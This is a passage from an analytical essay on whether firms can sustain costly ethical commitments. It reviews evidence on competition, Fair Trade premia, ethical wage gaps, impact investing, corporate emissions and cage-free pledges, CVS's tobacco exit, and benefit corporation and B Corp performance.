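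Bartling and colleagues had roughly a hundred decision-makers in each group, too few to rule out a small effect of the market. The design is also a weak test of rivalry, because two people splitting a sum have no competitors. Falk and Szech ran a version of their own experiment with more traders, and Breyer and Weimann note that many more mice died in it than in the two-person version. Both versions had ten rounds, so repetition can't explain that difference. But a larger market makes it easier for someone willing to let a mouse die to find a partner who agrees, so more mice could die without anyone's values changing.

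### Forty-five designs for one question

Such disputes are hard to settle because each experiment uses one particular task to represent "competition" and "morality". Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked many research teams to design their own test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs online at the same time, assigning 18,123 participants at random. Each design had one group that competed and one that did not. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competing group earned a bonus for reporting more than a stranger. In another, participants competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

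Huber and colleagues expressed the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the behaviour. Pooled across all the designs, competition worsened behaviour by 0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. An effect of 0.086 would reduce the share of people acting honestly from 50% to about 46%.

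Results differed between designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single new experiment of typical size could plausibly find anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 to a beneficial effect of 0.31, so one striking experiment, whether with mice or leprosy patients, is weak evidence about competition in general.

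Huber and colleagues tested whether the type of moral choice, the presence of prize money, or a direct link between bad behaviour and winning explained the variation. Together these factors explained at most 6% of it. Four designs had uneven dropout, and allowing for this reduced the pooled effect to about 0.066. The participants were strangers playing online for small sums, and none of them had a business to lose. The experiments measure whether competition weakens people's scruples, but a firm undercut by rivals faces other pressures too.

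### When customers want the misconduct

By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes field research that found competition deters corporate misconduct. Firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety, had lower injury rates, and more often tied executives' pay to environmental and social goals. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their product markets afterward, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure.

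This can be reconciled with the New York garage results, because in both cases competition makes it easier for customers to leave. A driver with a faulty car wants a false pass, even though the pollution harms other people, whereas a customer who disapproves of a firm's conduct, or has suffered from it, wants the firm to behave better. Bennett and colleagues' results for luxury cars support this explanation. Owners of these cars were less likely to switch stations when alternatives were nearby, and extra rivals had no detectable effect on their pass rates.

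In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao set up a laboratory market in which the cheaper product harmed a third party, and many buyers and sellers paid to avoid the harm. Bartling and colleagues nevertheless cite that study as a reason not to conclude that markets leave morals intact. In a later laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber raised consumers' incomes and found that responsible products took a larger share of purchases, as Shleifer's theory predicts. The number of rivals need not matter much. In Thanassoulis's (2022) theoretical model, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional reaction.

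In theory, the garages are close to the worst case because prices are fixed, customers want the misconduct, and the people it harms are not customers. Yet the average effect of competition was modest. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby rivals led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years, during which cars failed about two million tests. The damage may have been much larger than that proportion suggests, since the dirtiest 5% of cars produce half of all emissions. A strict garage, however, lost only some of the owners whose cars it failed. None of these studies covers a firm whose principles require it to turn away a large part of its business, so the small average effects may not hold for such a firm.

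## What customers, employees and investors pay for restraint

Many ethical firms, unlike New York's strict garages, get back part of what their restraint costs. Some customers pay more for goods they approve of, some employees work for less, and some investors accept lower returns. People tend to exaggerate their generosity in surveys, so the best evidence is what they do when their own money is at stake.

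### Customers

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, cite a 2006 survey in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade coffee. Its growers receive a guaranteed minimum price and a premium. To see what shoppers actually do, Hainmueller and colleagues ran two experiments in 26 stores of a grocery chain in New England in 2008 and 2009.

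In the first experiment, the researchers put a Fair Trade label on the bins of two popular coffees for four weeks. For another four weeks, the bins had a placebo label of the same size that showed only the brand. Half the stores started with each label. Sales were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

In the second experiment, both coffees carried a Fair Trade label throughout. For four weeks they cost a dollar a pound more, and the label linked the higher price to Fair Trade. Sales of the French Roast held steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. When the cheaper blend went from $10.99 to $11.99, it lost about 30% of its sales, apparently to the only other coffee priced at $10.99.

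The French Roast result is striking because coffee buyers are usually sensitive to price. Past promotions in the same stores suggest that an 8% price rise would normally cut sales by about a third. However, the French Roast estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from a 13% fall in sales to an 18% rise.

The extra dollar was about ten times the growers' premium, which was 10 cents a pound at the time, so sales to shoppers like the French Roast buyers could more than cover the cost of restraint. But there may not be many such shoppers. Americans spent about $1.4 billion on Fair Trade goods in 2011, or less than $5 each. An eight-week experiment also can't show how long shoppers will keep paying extra.

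### How free entry uses up a premium

A premium also attracts other sellers who want a share of it. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, followed this process in the records of a large association of Central American coffee cooperatives. Any cooperative that meets the Fair Trade standards and pays for inspection can join the scheme, but nobody guarantees that it will find a Fair Trade buyer. The expected gain per certified pound is

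*B* = *s*[*ρ* + max(0, *f* − *p*)] − *c*,

where *s* is the share of certified coffee that sells as Fair Trade, *ρ* is the premium, *f* is the guaranteed minimum price, *p* is the market price and *c* is the cost of certification. Growers keep joining while they expect *B* to be positive. Each new member reduces *s*, because the number of Fair Trade buyers hasn't changed, and entry stops when the expected gain is zero. With a premium of 10 cents, a certification cost of 3 cents and a market price above the minimum, that happens when *s* is 30%.

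The records fit this prediction well. When the minimum price had no effect, the association sold about 32% of its coffee as Fair Trade. Around 2001, when the market price collapsed to more than 60 cents below the Fair Trade price, the share fell to as little as 13%. From 1997 to 2009, growers gained an average of 2.5 cents a pound after certification costs, on coffee with an average market price of $1.07. Over the last five of those years, they lost 1.2 cents a pound.

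The same thing can happen to any restraint that rivals can copy. If customers pay 12 extra for a restraint that costs 10, other firms will adopt it until the premium falls towards 10. The original firm loses its extra profit but can still afford to keep the commitment. It is worse off if, like the coffee growers, it has to pay for the restraint on all its output but can sell only part of that output at the higher price.

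### Employees

Workers may accept lower pay from an employer they approve of. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, posed as an employer on Mechanical Turk, an online market for very short jobs, and asked 434 workers for the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

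Burbano then worked with a start-up that advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site where freelancers bid for longer projects. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, compared with $131 for the others. There were only 79 bids, and a few very high ones widened the gap. Leaving out extreme bids and allowing for differences between applicants reduced the gap from $58 to about $30.

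Ethical conduct may also attract better workers. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry firm and advertised in 12 American cities. They randomly offered 1,103 interested people either $11 or $15 an hour. A randomly chosen half of the job descriptions included four sentences about the firm's at-cost work for charities. Those sentences increased applications by 24%, about three-quarters as much as the extra $4 an hour did.

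Hedblom and colleagues hired 170 of the applicants for ten days. By their estimates, recruits who had read about the charity work took 15% less time per item and were slightly more accurate, although they chose to work fewer hours. The savings would cover a $1 million annual programme at a firm with 766 such workers, or 411 if the firm also has to pay for checking their work. This break-even calculation applies to commitments with a fixed cost, such as an annual donation. Being larger does not help a firm in this way when the cost grows with output, as a premium on each pound of coffee does.

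Permanent jobs are a better guide to what a firm can save year after year. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) used records on Sweden's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017 to compare men in the same detailed occupation and year, adjusting for education and military aptitude scores. Men in the 20% of sectors that survey respondents considered most environmentally sustainable earned about 8% less than similar men elsewhere. Among people who had worked in both kinds of sector, the gap was about 5%. The researchers found no evidence that shorter hours or faster pay growth made up the difference.

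Lower wages give a firm an advantage over its direct rivals only if the gap is within its industry, because a gap between sectors lowers wages for the rivals too. The gap within an industry was about 4% at the firms with the best environmental ratings. That figure is only a rough guide to how much pay staff would give up for a costly commitment, since a good rating may also come from clean technology that cost the firm nothing extra.

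A firm's good works can also make some staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them shirked when the employer did something socially responsible. They suggest that the workers felt they had already done some good and so allowed themselves to cheat, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The quality of the work did not change significantly, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

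The data-entry study, which List also worked on, found almost the opposite. On days when the screen reminded workers that they were helping a charity, they worked faster and took 42% less paid time between tasks. Monitoring may explain the difference, because the data-entry system stopped the clock after two minutes without activity, which left less room for cheating.

### Investors

Some investors knowingly accept lower returns. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compares ordinary venture capital funds with impact funds, which pursue a social or environmental aim as well as profit. The impact funds returned 4.7 percentage points less a year. Over ten years, £1 million would grow to £2.59 million at 10% a year but only £1.68 million at 5.3%. Investors' choices between funds imply that they were willing to accept an expected return 2.5 to 3.7 points lower, which is somewhat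 less than the actual gap.

Foundations, development organisations, public pension funds and Europeans were among the most willing to pay. Barber and colleagues found little willingness among investors under legal restrictions such as ERISA, the American law on private-sector pension plans. An ethical firm may not receive the whole discount. A fund may earn less because it bought shares on ordinary terms in businesses that turned out to be less profitable. Venture funds also eventually sell their stakes, possibly to buyers who don't share their aims.

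Other investors refuse to hold shares in companies they disapprove of. This could help an ethical firm by making capital more expensive for its less scrupulous rivals, but the effect is tiny because other investors buy the shares. In the standard model of portfolio choice, those buyers end up with more of the boycotted shares than they would like, and they want a higher return for the added risk. If boycotters hold a fraction *θ* of all wealth, the required return rises by

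*γm*σ²(1 − *ρ*²) × *θ*/(1 − *θ*),

where *γ* measures investors' aversion to risk, *m* is the boycotted companies' share of the market, σ is the volatility of their shares and *ρ* is now the correlation between those shares and the rest of the market. Suppose that *γ* is 3, *m* is 1%, σ is 20% and *ρ* is 0.8. If investors with a fifth of all wealth join the boycott, the required return rises by about 0.01 percentage points, which costs a company with £100 million of capital about £11,000 a year. Even if half of all wealth joined, the cost would be only about £43,000. Shares that move closely with the rest of the market are easy to replace, so neither side needs much compensation to trade.

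### Adding the contributions

A hypothetical chocolate maker has sales of £10 million, half from premium bars and half from cheap ones. Its wage bill would normally be £2.5 million. It spends £500,000 a year on inspectors to make sure that no children work on the farms that supply its cocoa.

The company raises the price of its premium bars by 8% and keeps the price of its cheaper bars the same. If no customers leave, this brings in an extra £400,000. If the company instead loses one premium sale in eight, and each bar costs 60% of its old price to make, the gain is only £100,000. That loss of sales is close to the pessimistic end of the French Roast estimate. Staff accept 4% less pay, which saves another £100,000. A foundation provides £1 million of the company's capital and accepts a return 3 percentage points below the usual one, which saves £30,000.

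| | No premium sales lost | One premium sale in eight lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| **Employees** | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| **Investors** | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| **Total** | £530,000 | £230,000 |
| **Cost of the inspectors** | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| **Net cost** | −£30,000 | £270,000 |

Customers have the largest effect in this example because sales are much larger than wages or capital. A consultancy with the same sales and a £6 million wage bill would save £240,000 by spending 4% less on pay. The example probably overstates the chocolate maker's gains, since the Swedish wage gap relates to environmental ratings rather than child labour, and few small firms will find a foundation willing to invest.

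### Claims that outsiders can check

A rival could print the same claim on its wrappers without hiring any inspectors. If everyone believed the claim, the rival would collect the same £530,000 and keep all of it, while the honest firm would keep £30,000.

Buyers would struggle to tell whether a product was made under good working conditions, because these are a *credence attribute*, which buyers can't observe even after using the product. They can see a chocolate bar's price in the shop and judge its taste at home, but it tastes the same however the cocoa pickers were treated. Hainmueller and colleagues explain that an independent label can make such an attribute visible when people buy.

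People will sometimes pay for a claim they can't check. Burbano's workers asked for less pay after reading a few sentences, and on Mechanical Turk the employer was fictitious. A dishonest firm can benefit from that trust as easily as an honest one, at least until it is exposed. In Sweden, wages were higher in years when bad news damaged a firm's environmental or social reputation, which fits the idea that staff accept lower pay only while they believe in their employer.

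Labels work best for conduct that an inspector can observe regularly, such as the price a roaster pays for beans. A promise to withdraw a dangerous product is much harder to certify because the promise may go untested for years.

### When strangers benefit

Even a restraint that everyone can verify earns less if its benefits go to strangers. Suppose a factory has 1,000 customers, each of whom would value a cleaner river at £5, and cleaning it would cost £2 per customer. Together they would get £5,000 of benefit for £2,000. But if each purchase pays for a thousandth of the clean-up, a customer who cares only about the river gets half a penny of benefit from her own £2. She gets the rest whether or not she pays. If she spent the £2 on a safer product instead, she would get the whole benefit.

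People who pay to benefit strangers therefore do so largely for other reasons, such as the satisfaction of having contributed. In 2011, American sales of Fair Trade goods were about one-fortieth of sales of certified organic products, which many people buy for their own health. The comparison is only suggestive, because organic certification also started several years earlier.

Restraint towards strangers can earn a firm more if people see it as a sign of how the firm will treat them. In Burbano's Mechanical Turk experiment, workers who took the employer's charitable giving as a sign that it treated its staff well asked for 3.9 cents less than workers who did not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that workers accepted part of the discount because they expected to be treated well themselves. A firm can send that signal cheaply, since some of the messages in the experiment described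 donations of just 1% of profits. A firm that gives up a much larger share on principle may therefore earn little more goodwill.

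## Public promises by single firms

Managers can withdraw a public promise, but they still have a reason to keep it if breaking it would cost the firm more than keeping it. If they break it, customers may leave, staff may resign or want more pay, and someone may sue.

Suppose a supermarket has promised to stop selling eggs from caged hens, and would make an extra £5 million by breaking that promise. If people noticed, it would lose £20 million because customers and staff would leave. Breaking the promise would therefore lose money on average if the chance of their noticing were more than one in four. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review for animal advocates, cites a survey in which 46% of a large American grocer's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free promise. But in another survey, 56% of egg buyers didn't know whether their shops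 had made such a promise.

The firm also controls much of what outsiders hear. It usually picks the deadline, decides whether to report progress, and can reword the promise later. It gets praise as soon as it announces the promise, but most of the cost may come ten years later, under a different chief executive.

### Emission targets for 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change), tracked 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the companies' answers to a yearly survey by CDP, which collects climate disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from a firm's own operations or from the energy it bought.

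| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Target missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target "disappeared" if the firm stopped reporting on it before the final survey without having met it, but kept answering CDP's other questions. Only 15% of these firms stopped reporting on their targets in 2020, so the pandemic explains few of the cases. Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the firms whose target disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, and instead listed two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

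A target that disappeared was not necessarily missed. Jiang and colleagues think some firms were replacing their targets with more ambitious ones, and the firms whose targets disappeared cut emissions, as a group, about as much as those that met their targets. But the researchers could calculate the result for disappeared targets that covered total emissions, and 63% of the firms with such targets would have missed them. If that share held for all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short, or 28% instead of 8.5%.

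The failures drew little attention. Of the 88 firms that reported a miss to CDP, only 26 acknowledged it in a sustainability report that the researchers could find. The media covered three of the 88 and none of the disappearances. Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, although media sentiment and ratings had improved when firms announced the targets. If the supermarket's chance of being noticed were 3 in 88, the penalty would have to exceed about £147 million to outweigh a gain of £5 million.

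Publicity may have hurt the few firms that received it. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected over about two weeks after headlines about their missed targets, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the headlines caused this. But all three firms in the news had admitted the failure themselves, so a firm that wanted to avoid bad publicity had good reason to keep quiet.

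The 61% success rate probably overstates how often firms keep costly promises in general. Companies reported their own results, and those with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than other firms in the CDP data. Some of the cuts may also have paid for themselves through lower energy bills.

### Cage-free egg pledges

Campaigners have watched food companies' egg pledges much more closely. Most of these pledges date from 2015 or later, and more than 1,000 fell due in 2025. By February 2026, according to Faunalytics, companies had met 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, compared with 93% of those with a 2024 deadline. Since the 64% includes pledges due in earlier years, the rate for 2025 alone must be lower. Both percentages give a small restaurant chain's pledge the same weight as Walmart's, regardless of how many eggs each company uses.

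Most American food manufacturers kept their cage-free egg pledges, including Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey's, according to *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) by The Humane League, which campaigns for the pledges. Several of the biggest American grocers did not. In 2022, according to the poultry industry news site WATTAgNet, Walmart and Kroger announced that they would miss the deadline, and cage-free eggs made up only 20% of egg sales at Walmart's American stores. Kroger has since capped its goal at 70%, according to *Kroger's Cage-Free Egg Policy* (Rosas, 2026). Target had reached about 70% in 2023, but it also missed the deadline and had not set a new one by July 2025.

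The most likely explanation is that a grocer's customers see the price of the eggs. A manufacturer can spread the extra cost over a whole cake or use less egg, as PepsiCo has done in some products. A grocer that keeps its pledge has to stop selling the cheapest eggs. In July 2025 those eggs cost an average of $2.67 a dozen and cage-free eggs about a dollar more, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Activists pressure Target to set new goal after missing its cage-free eggs* (2025). In an American study that Faunalytics cites, 55% of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs. If one supermarket stops selling caged eggs, those shoppers can buy them at another.

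This disadvantage shrinks once most rivals have made the same change. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reported that seven of Britain's ten largest supermarket chains and nearly all the major German ones had stopped selling eggs from caged hens entirely.

Laws also help firms keep their cage-free pledges. The European Union banned the barest type of cage in 2012, although it still allows larger "enriched" cages, and companies in Europe have met 70% of the pledges due by 2025. In the United States, eleven states restrict cages. Cage-free hens have risen to nearly half the national flock, which The Minnesota Star Tribune attributes largely to such laws. Where a state bans the sale of caged eggs, a grocer that stops selling them is complying with the law, so the tracking figures overstate how much the promises achieved on their own.

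Some global companies kept their promise only where it was easiest. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release based on companies' own reports, describes ten firms that had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels met its standard, but none of its hotels in Greater China did. The American figure includes hotels that serve no eggs. Marriott's managed hotels in Greater China spent 59% of their egg budget on cage-free eggs, so short supply can't be the only reason for IHG's result there. But a hotel that buys mostly cage-free eggs could still fail IHG's standard, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

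The ten firms changed their promises in several ways. Sodexo, a catering company, extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Kraft Heinz now commits to cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. The restaurant group Inspire Brands no longer states its global goal on its website. LiveNews.co.nz also reports that Unilever has said it will end its commitment to reach 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. By 2023, the company had reached 100% in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania.

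Companies that missed the deadline often blame shortages and bird flu. But in a survey of 37 American egg producers, almost half expected brief shortages of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026, and none expected a lasting one. Public pressure has led some companies to change their plans. The grocery group Ahold Delhaize had delayed its 2025 deadline, but committed to a new goal for 2032 after a campaign against the company.

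Companies have done far worse at keeping pledges to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat. The 2016 Better Chicken Commitment requires more space, better housing, slower-growing breeds, more humane slaughter and outside checks. Companies had met only 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and 76% had not publicly reported their progress. Faunalytics puts the extra production cost at 6% to 22%, close to the 8% to 19% for cage-free eggs. The gap in compliance is therefore probably due more to the number of changes required, producers' resistance to slower-growing breeds and the campaign's shorter history than to a difference in cost.

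We can learn little about firm survival from this. PepsiCo kept its American pledge and Walmart dropped its own. Both are still in business, as we would expect, since eggs are a small part of what they sell.

### CVS stops selling tobacco

In September 2014 CVS became the first national pharmacy chain in the United States to stop selling tobacco. *CVS Claims Smokers Just Quit*, from the convenience stores' trade association NACS, cites an estimate that this cost the chain $2 billion in annual sales across 7,600 stores. That was roughly 1.4% of the company's total revenue that year, about $139 billion, and the lost profit would have been much smaller than $2 billion.

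CVS kept growing after it stopped selling cigarettes, bought the health insurer Aetna in 2018 and has not gone back to selling them. Its chief executive called tobacco "inconsistent with our purpose", and a company that sells healthcare may have won some business by giving it up. The case shows that a large firm can afford to drop a minor product, but a firm that depended on tobacco sales could not have done the same.

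*Impact of CVS pharmacy's discontinuance of tobacco sales on cigarette purchasing (2012-2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) used household purchase records to test whether smokers simply went elsewhere. It compared people who had bought cigarettes only at CVS with people who had bought them only at other shops. The CVS customers were 38% more likely to stop buying cigarettes for at least six months. CVS funded the study and its employees carried it out, though outside experts reviewed it for the journal.

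The effect on total sales is less clear. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *One Year after Ending Tobacco Sales* gives CVS's early finding that cigarette sales fell by an extra 1% over eight months in states where it had at least 15% of the market. CVS put this at 95 million packs, or five per smoker. The later journal article found a fall of only 0.14 packs per smoker per month, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Consumers buy fewer cigarettes after CVS stops selling them*. That is about one pack over eight months, so 95 million is probably too high. Even the smaller fall is evidence against the excuse that "someone else will do it anyway", because other shops replaced most of the cigarettes that CVS stopped selling, but apparently not all.

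The other big pharmacy chains did not follow CVS in ending tobacco sales. In 2017 NACS reported that Walgreens still sold tobacco and was focusing more on helping smokers quit. CVS therefore kept its promise for years while its main rivals avoided the same cost.

### One visible act or many decisions

CVS had to remove cigarettes from its shelves only once. Any customer can see whether they are back, and to sell them again the company would have to make a new decision and probably defend it in public. A cage-free pledge, by contrast, requires a company's buyers to choose the more expensive eggs every time they renew a contract. Shoppers can't tell whether a chain's cage-free share has slipped from 80% to 70%, and managers can slow down each time they set the annual budget. An emissions target depends on many decisions about vehicles, boilers and suppliers, and outsiders usually learn the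 result only if the firm publishes it.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because CVS is one company and gave up a small share of its sales. Many manufacturers also kept their egg pledges, even though doing so took years of purchasing decisions. Firms can make such promises easier to check by setting yearly targets and publishing figures for each country, but some restraints, such as an AI developer's safety framework, will always require judgment. If the managers who would lose money by withdrawing a dangerous product also decide what counts as dangerous, they can drop the restraint in practice without changing the promise's wording.

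### When the law enforces a promise

A public promise is rarely a contract, because the public usually gives the firm nothing in return. People who want to enforce one therefore tend to rely on consumer protection law, which covers statements that mislead buyers. A court can check a claim about the present, such as "All our eggs are cage-free." A pledge such as "We will use only cage-free eggs by 2025" is harder to challenge, because a firm can sincerely intend to meet a goal and still miss it. Courts have often treated vaguer statements, such as a commitment to "doing business the right way", as advertising talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on.

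A case in Washington, D.C., has weakened that last defence. In 2021 Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola for presenting itself as sustainable while relying on huge quantities of single-use plastic. The trial court dismissed the case because it saw the statements as general goals, not a specific promise to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coca-Cola Must Face Suit Over Sustainability After Appeal* (2024). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the court also said judges could not be expected to decide whether a company was truly committed to a "world without waste".

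The appeals court revived the case against Coca-Cola in August 2024. It held that a company's statements about its goals can mislead if reasonable consumers take them to mean that the company is acting on those goals or intends to. According to Global Relay's *DC appeals court’s noteworthy interpretation of ‘greenwashing’ in Coca-Cola case*, judges could also consider the overall impression that a company's website and Twitter posts gave together. The court did not find that Coca-Cola had misled anyone, and the ruling concerns only the District of Columbia's consumer protection law.

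Laws against deception, including those the Federal Trade Commission enforces, give a firm a reason not to advertise a commitment it has abandoned, but little reason to keep it. If Earth Island won its lawsuit against Coca-Cola, the company could probably comply by changing its advertising, without using any less plastic.

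## Benefit corporations and certified B Corps

A company can give a commitment more legal weight by writing it into its charter. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has offered a version of the benefit corporation for this purpose since 2013. Directors of these corporations have considerable freedom to put a mission ahead of profit but are rarely required to.

### How the Delaware form works

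The founders first name at least one specific public benefit in the charter. Under the Delaware Code, this can be almost any positive effect on people other than the shareholders, whether environmental, medical, artistic or religious. The benefit need not be costly or even measurable. A coffee roaster could promise "to pay growers at least 20% above the market price" or "to support coffee-growing communities", but the second promise would give a court little to check.

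The duty to balance this benefit against other interests leaves the directors wide discretion. Suppose the roaster chose the vaguer wording and pays growers a 20% premium. After a bad year, its directors could cut the premium to protect the dividend, or do the reverse. Either decision would normally satisfy the duty if the directors are informed and have no personal stake in it.

This freedom still matters when directors face a shareholder lawsuit or sell the company. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted to protect its public-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy of openly declining to maximise its value for shareholders. Directors of a benefit corporation could answer that their charter requires them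 to weigh other interests. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must also generally get the best price once they decide to sell control. Those of a benefit corporation may accept a lower bid from a buyer who would keep the mission.

Delaware requires a benefit corporation to report to its shareholders every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit. The company doesn't have to use an outside standard or publish the report. Staples and Sharma (2026), in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, describe most state laws as requiring a yearly report that uses a third party's standard.

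Shareholders in a large listed company need only a small stake to sue over the balancing duty. If the company is worth $10 billion, the $2 million minimum is 0.02% of the shares, which even a small fund could hold. The growers who would lose the premium could not sue. Enforcement therefore depends on shareholders who are willing to sue for an outcome that would lower their own company's profits.

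Shareholders can also vote to leave the form. Delaware has changed the required share of the votes twice.

| Period | Vote to adopt the form | Vote to leave it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 90% of every class of shares | Two-thirds |
| 2015 to July 2020 | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Since July 2020 | A majority | A majority |

Before the 2020 amendments, a founder with 35% of the shares could block a company from giving up its benefit corporation status. She now needs half the shares, or the support of other shareholders, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The amendments also made it easier to become a benefit corporation, and benefit corporations now include listed companies and some AI developers. In 2021 Veeva, a software company, became the first listed company to convert, with about 99% of the votes cast in favour.

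### Growth after certification

B Corp certification requires an outside assessment. Paelman, Van Cauwenberge and Vander Bauwhede (2020), in *Effect of B Corp Certification on Short-Term Growth*, explain that a company needed at least 80 out of 200 points on B Lab's assessment, which covered its governance and its treatment of workers, customers and the environment. Companies could earn the points in different ways, so two certified firms might not share any particular restraint. Studies of the label therefore don't measure the effect of any one costly commitment.

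In the first careful study of growth, Parker, Gamble, Moroz and Branzei (2019) found that revenue growth at North American companies slowed in the year after certification, and suggested that the audit had distracted managers from selling. To limit selection effects, they compared newly certified firms with firms that certified a year later. According to Paelman and colleagues, the slowdown was significant only for firms under ten years old and firms with fewer than ten employees.

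Paelman and colleagues applied the same design to European firms and found the opposite. Certification raised turnover growth by about 8 percentage points, in a sample where turnover grew by 22% a year on average. It had no significant effect on the growth of employment or assets.

However, in the raw averages, growth did not change significantly at the newly certified firms but fell at the comparison firms, which were being certified themselves in the later of the two years compared. If the audit slows a firm down, as Parker and colleagues suggested, some of the apparent benefit of certification may come from the audit slowing the comparison firms. The study also required accounts from before and after certification, so it left out any firm that closed in between.

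Paelman, Van Cauwenberge and Vander Bauwhede (2021), in *The Impact of B Corp Certification on Growth*, avoided the first problem by matching 129 certified European firms with 129 that had never been B Corps. The firms in each pair were in the same country and industry and had similar size, age and debt. The researchers followed the pairs for up to five years after certification. Turnover grew faster at the certified firms, and the advantage increased with time. The two groups' growth had not differed significantly in the six years before certification, so a lasting difference between them is a less likely explanation. A change that coincided with certification, such as the arrival of an ambitious new owner, could still explain the result.

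The study's treatment of drop-outs is a more serious weakness. The 129 firms came from 756 European companies that had ever held the certificate. Most of the others lacked the necessary accounts. The researchers excluded any company with less than four years of accounts, which would remove many firms that failed young, and dropped each firm from the data once its certificate lapsed. Suppose certification adds 10 points to growth at half the firms and nothing at the rest, and those that gained nothing leave after three years. The average gain among the remaining firms would then rise from 5 points to 10 without any firm doing better.

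### Profit, capital and the pandemic

Higher turnover does not necessarily mean higher profit. *The Role of B Corp Certification in Uncertain Times* (Podrecca, Cantele and Orzes, 2026) lists five studies that found certification had no significant effect on profitability. One of them, by Patel and Dahlin (2022), also found that owners' capital became a smaller and less stable share of certified companies' funding. That could leave a firm less protected against a run of losses, even while its sales grow. Research from 2024 is similarly mixed. Staples and Sharma report that Asma-Arikan and Tosun found certified firms performed about as well as others under some conditions, but worse under certain capital structures. Bringas-Fernández and colleagues found that certified firms had weaker results soon after certification, but that the gap later narrowed.

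Podrecca and colleagues tested whether B Corps coped better with the pandemic. They matched 87 of the 96 Italian companies certified by 2020 with similar uncertified firms and compared how each group's results changed from 2019. The median B Corp's return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets) was 1.4 percentage points better than expected in 2020 and 3.8 points better in 2021. Sales growth was stronger only in 2020.

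Few firms dropped out of this study, since 86 of the 87 had profit figures for 2021. But Podrecca and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect only an improvement and make significance easier to reach. The profitability results would narrowly pass the usual two-tailed test, but the finding that B Corps had lower costs relative to sales in 2021 would not. Selection is the larger problem, because the firms had chosen to certify before the pandemic, and the matching could not account for patient owners or loyal customers. Firms certified within a year of their founding benefited most, which suggests that committed founders may matter more than certification itself.

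### Survival of new benefit corporations

Staples and Sharma compared closures among all the benefit corporations they could identify that started in California in 2012 and 2013 with closures among a random sample of ordinary companies formed in the same years. By 2025, 18 of the 99 benefit corporations (18.2%) were still active, compared with 34 of the 138 ordinary companies (24.6%). These figures correspond to an average of about 13% of the remaining benefit corporations closing each year, and 11% of the remaining ordinary companies.

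The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a survival rate 17 percentage points lower for benefit corporations to one 4 points higher. That range is too wide to support Staples and Sharma's conclusion that a social mission does not materially affect survival. A study would need about 630 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one observed.

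Staples and Sharma excluded companies that had merged or converted to another form, so the results don't cover benefit corporations that disappeared in a takeover. They also excluded older firms that had switched to the benefit form, which survived at much higher rates than either group of start-ups. Including those firms with the start-ups would have made the legal form look protective, when in fact they had survived their riskiest years before adopting it.

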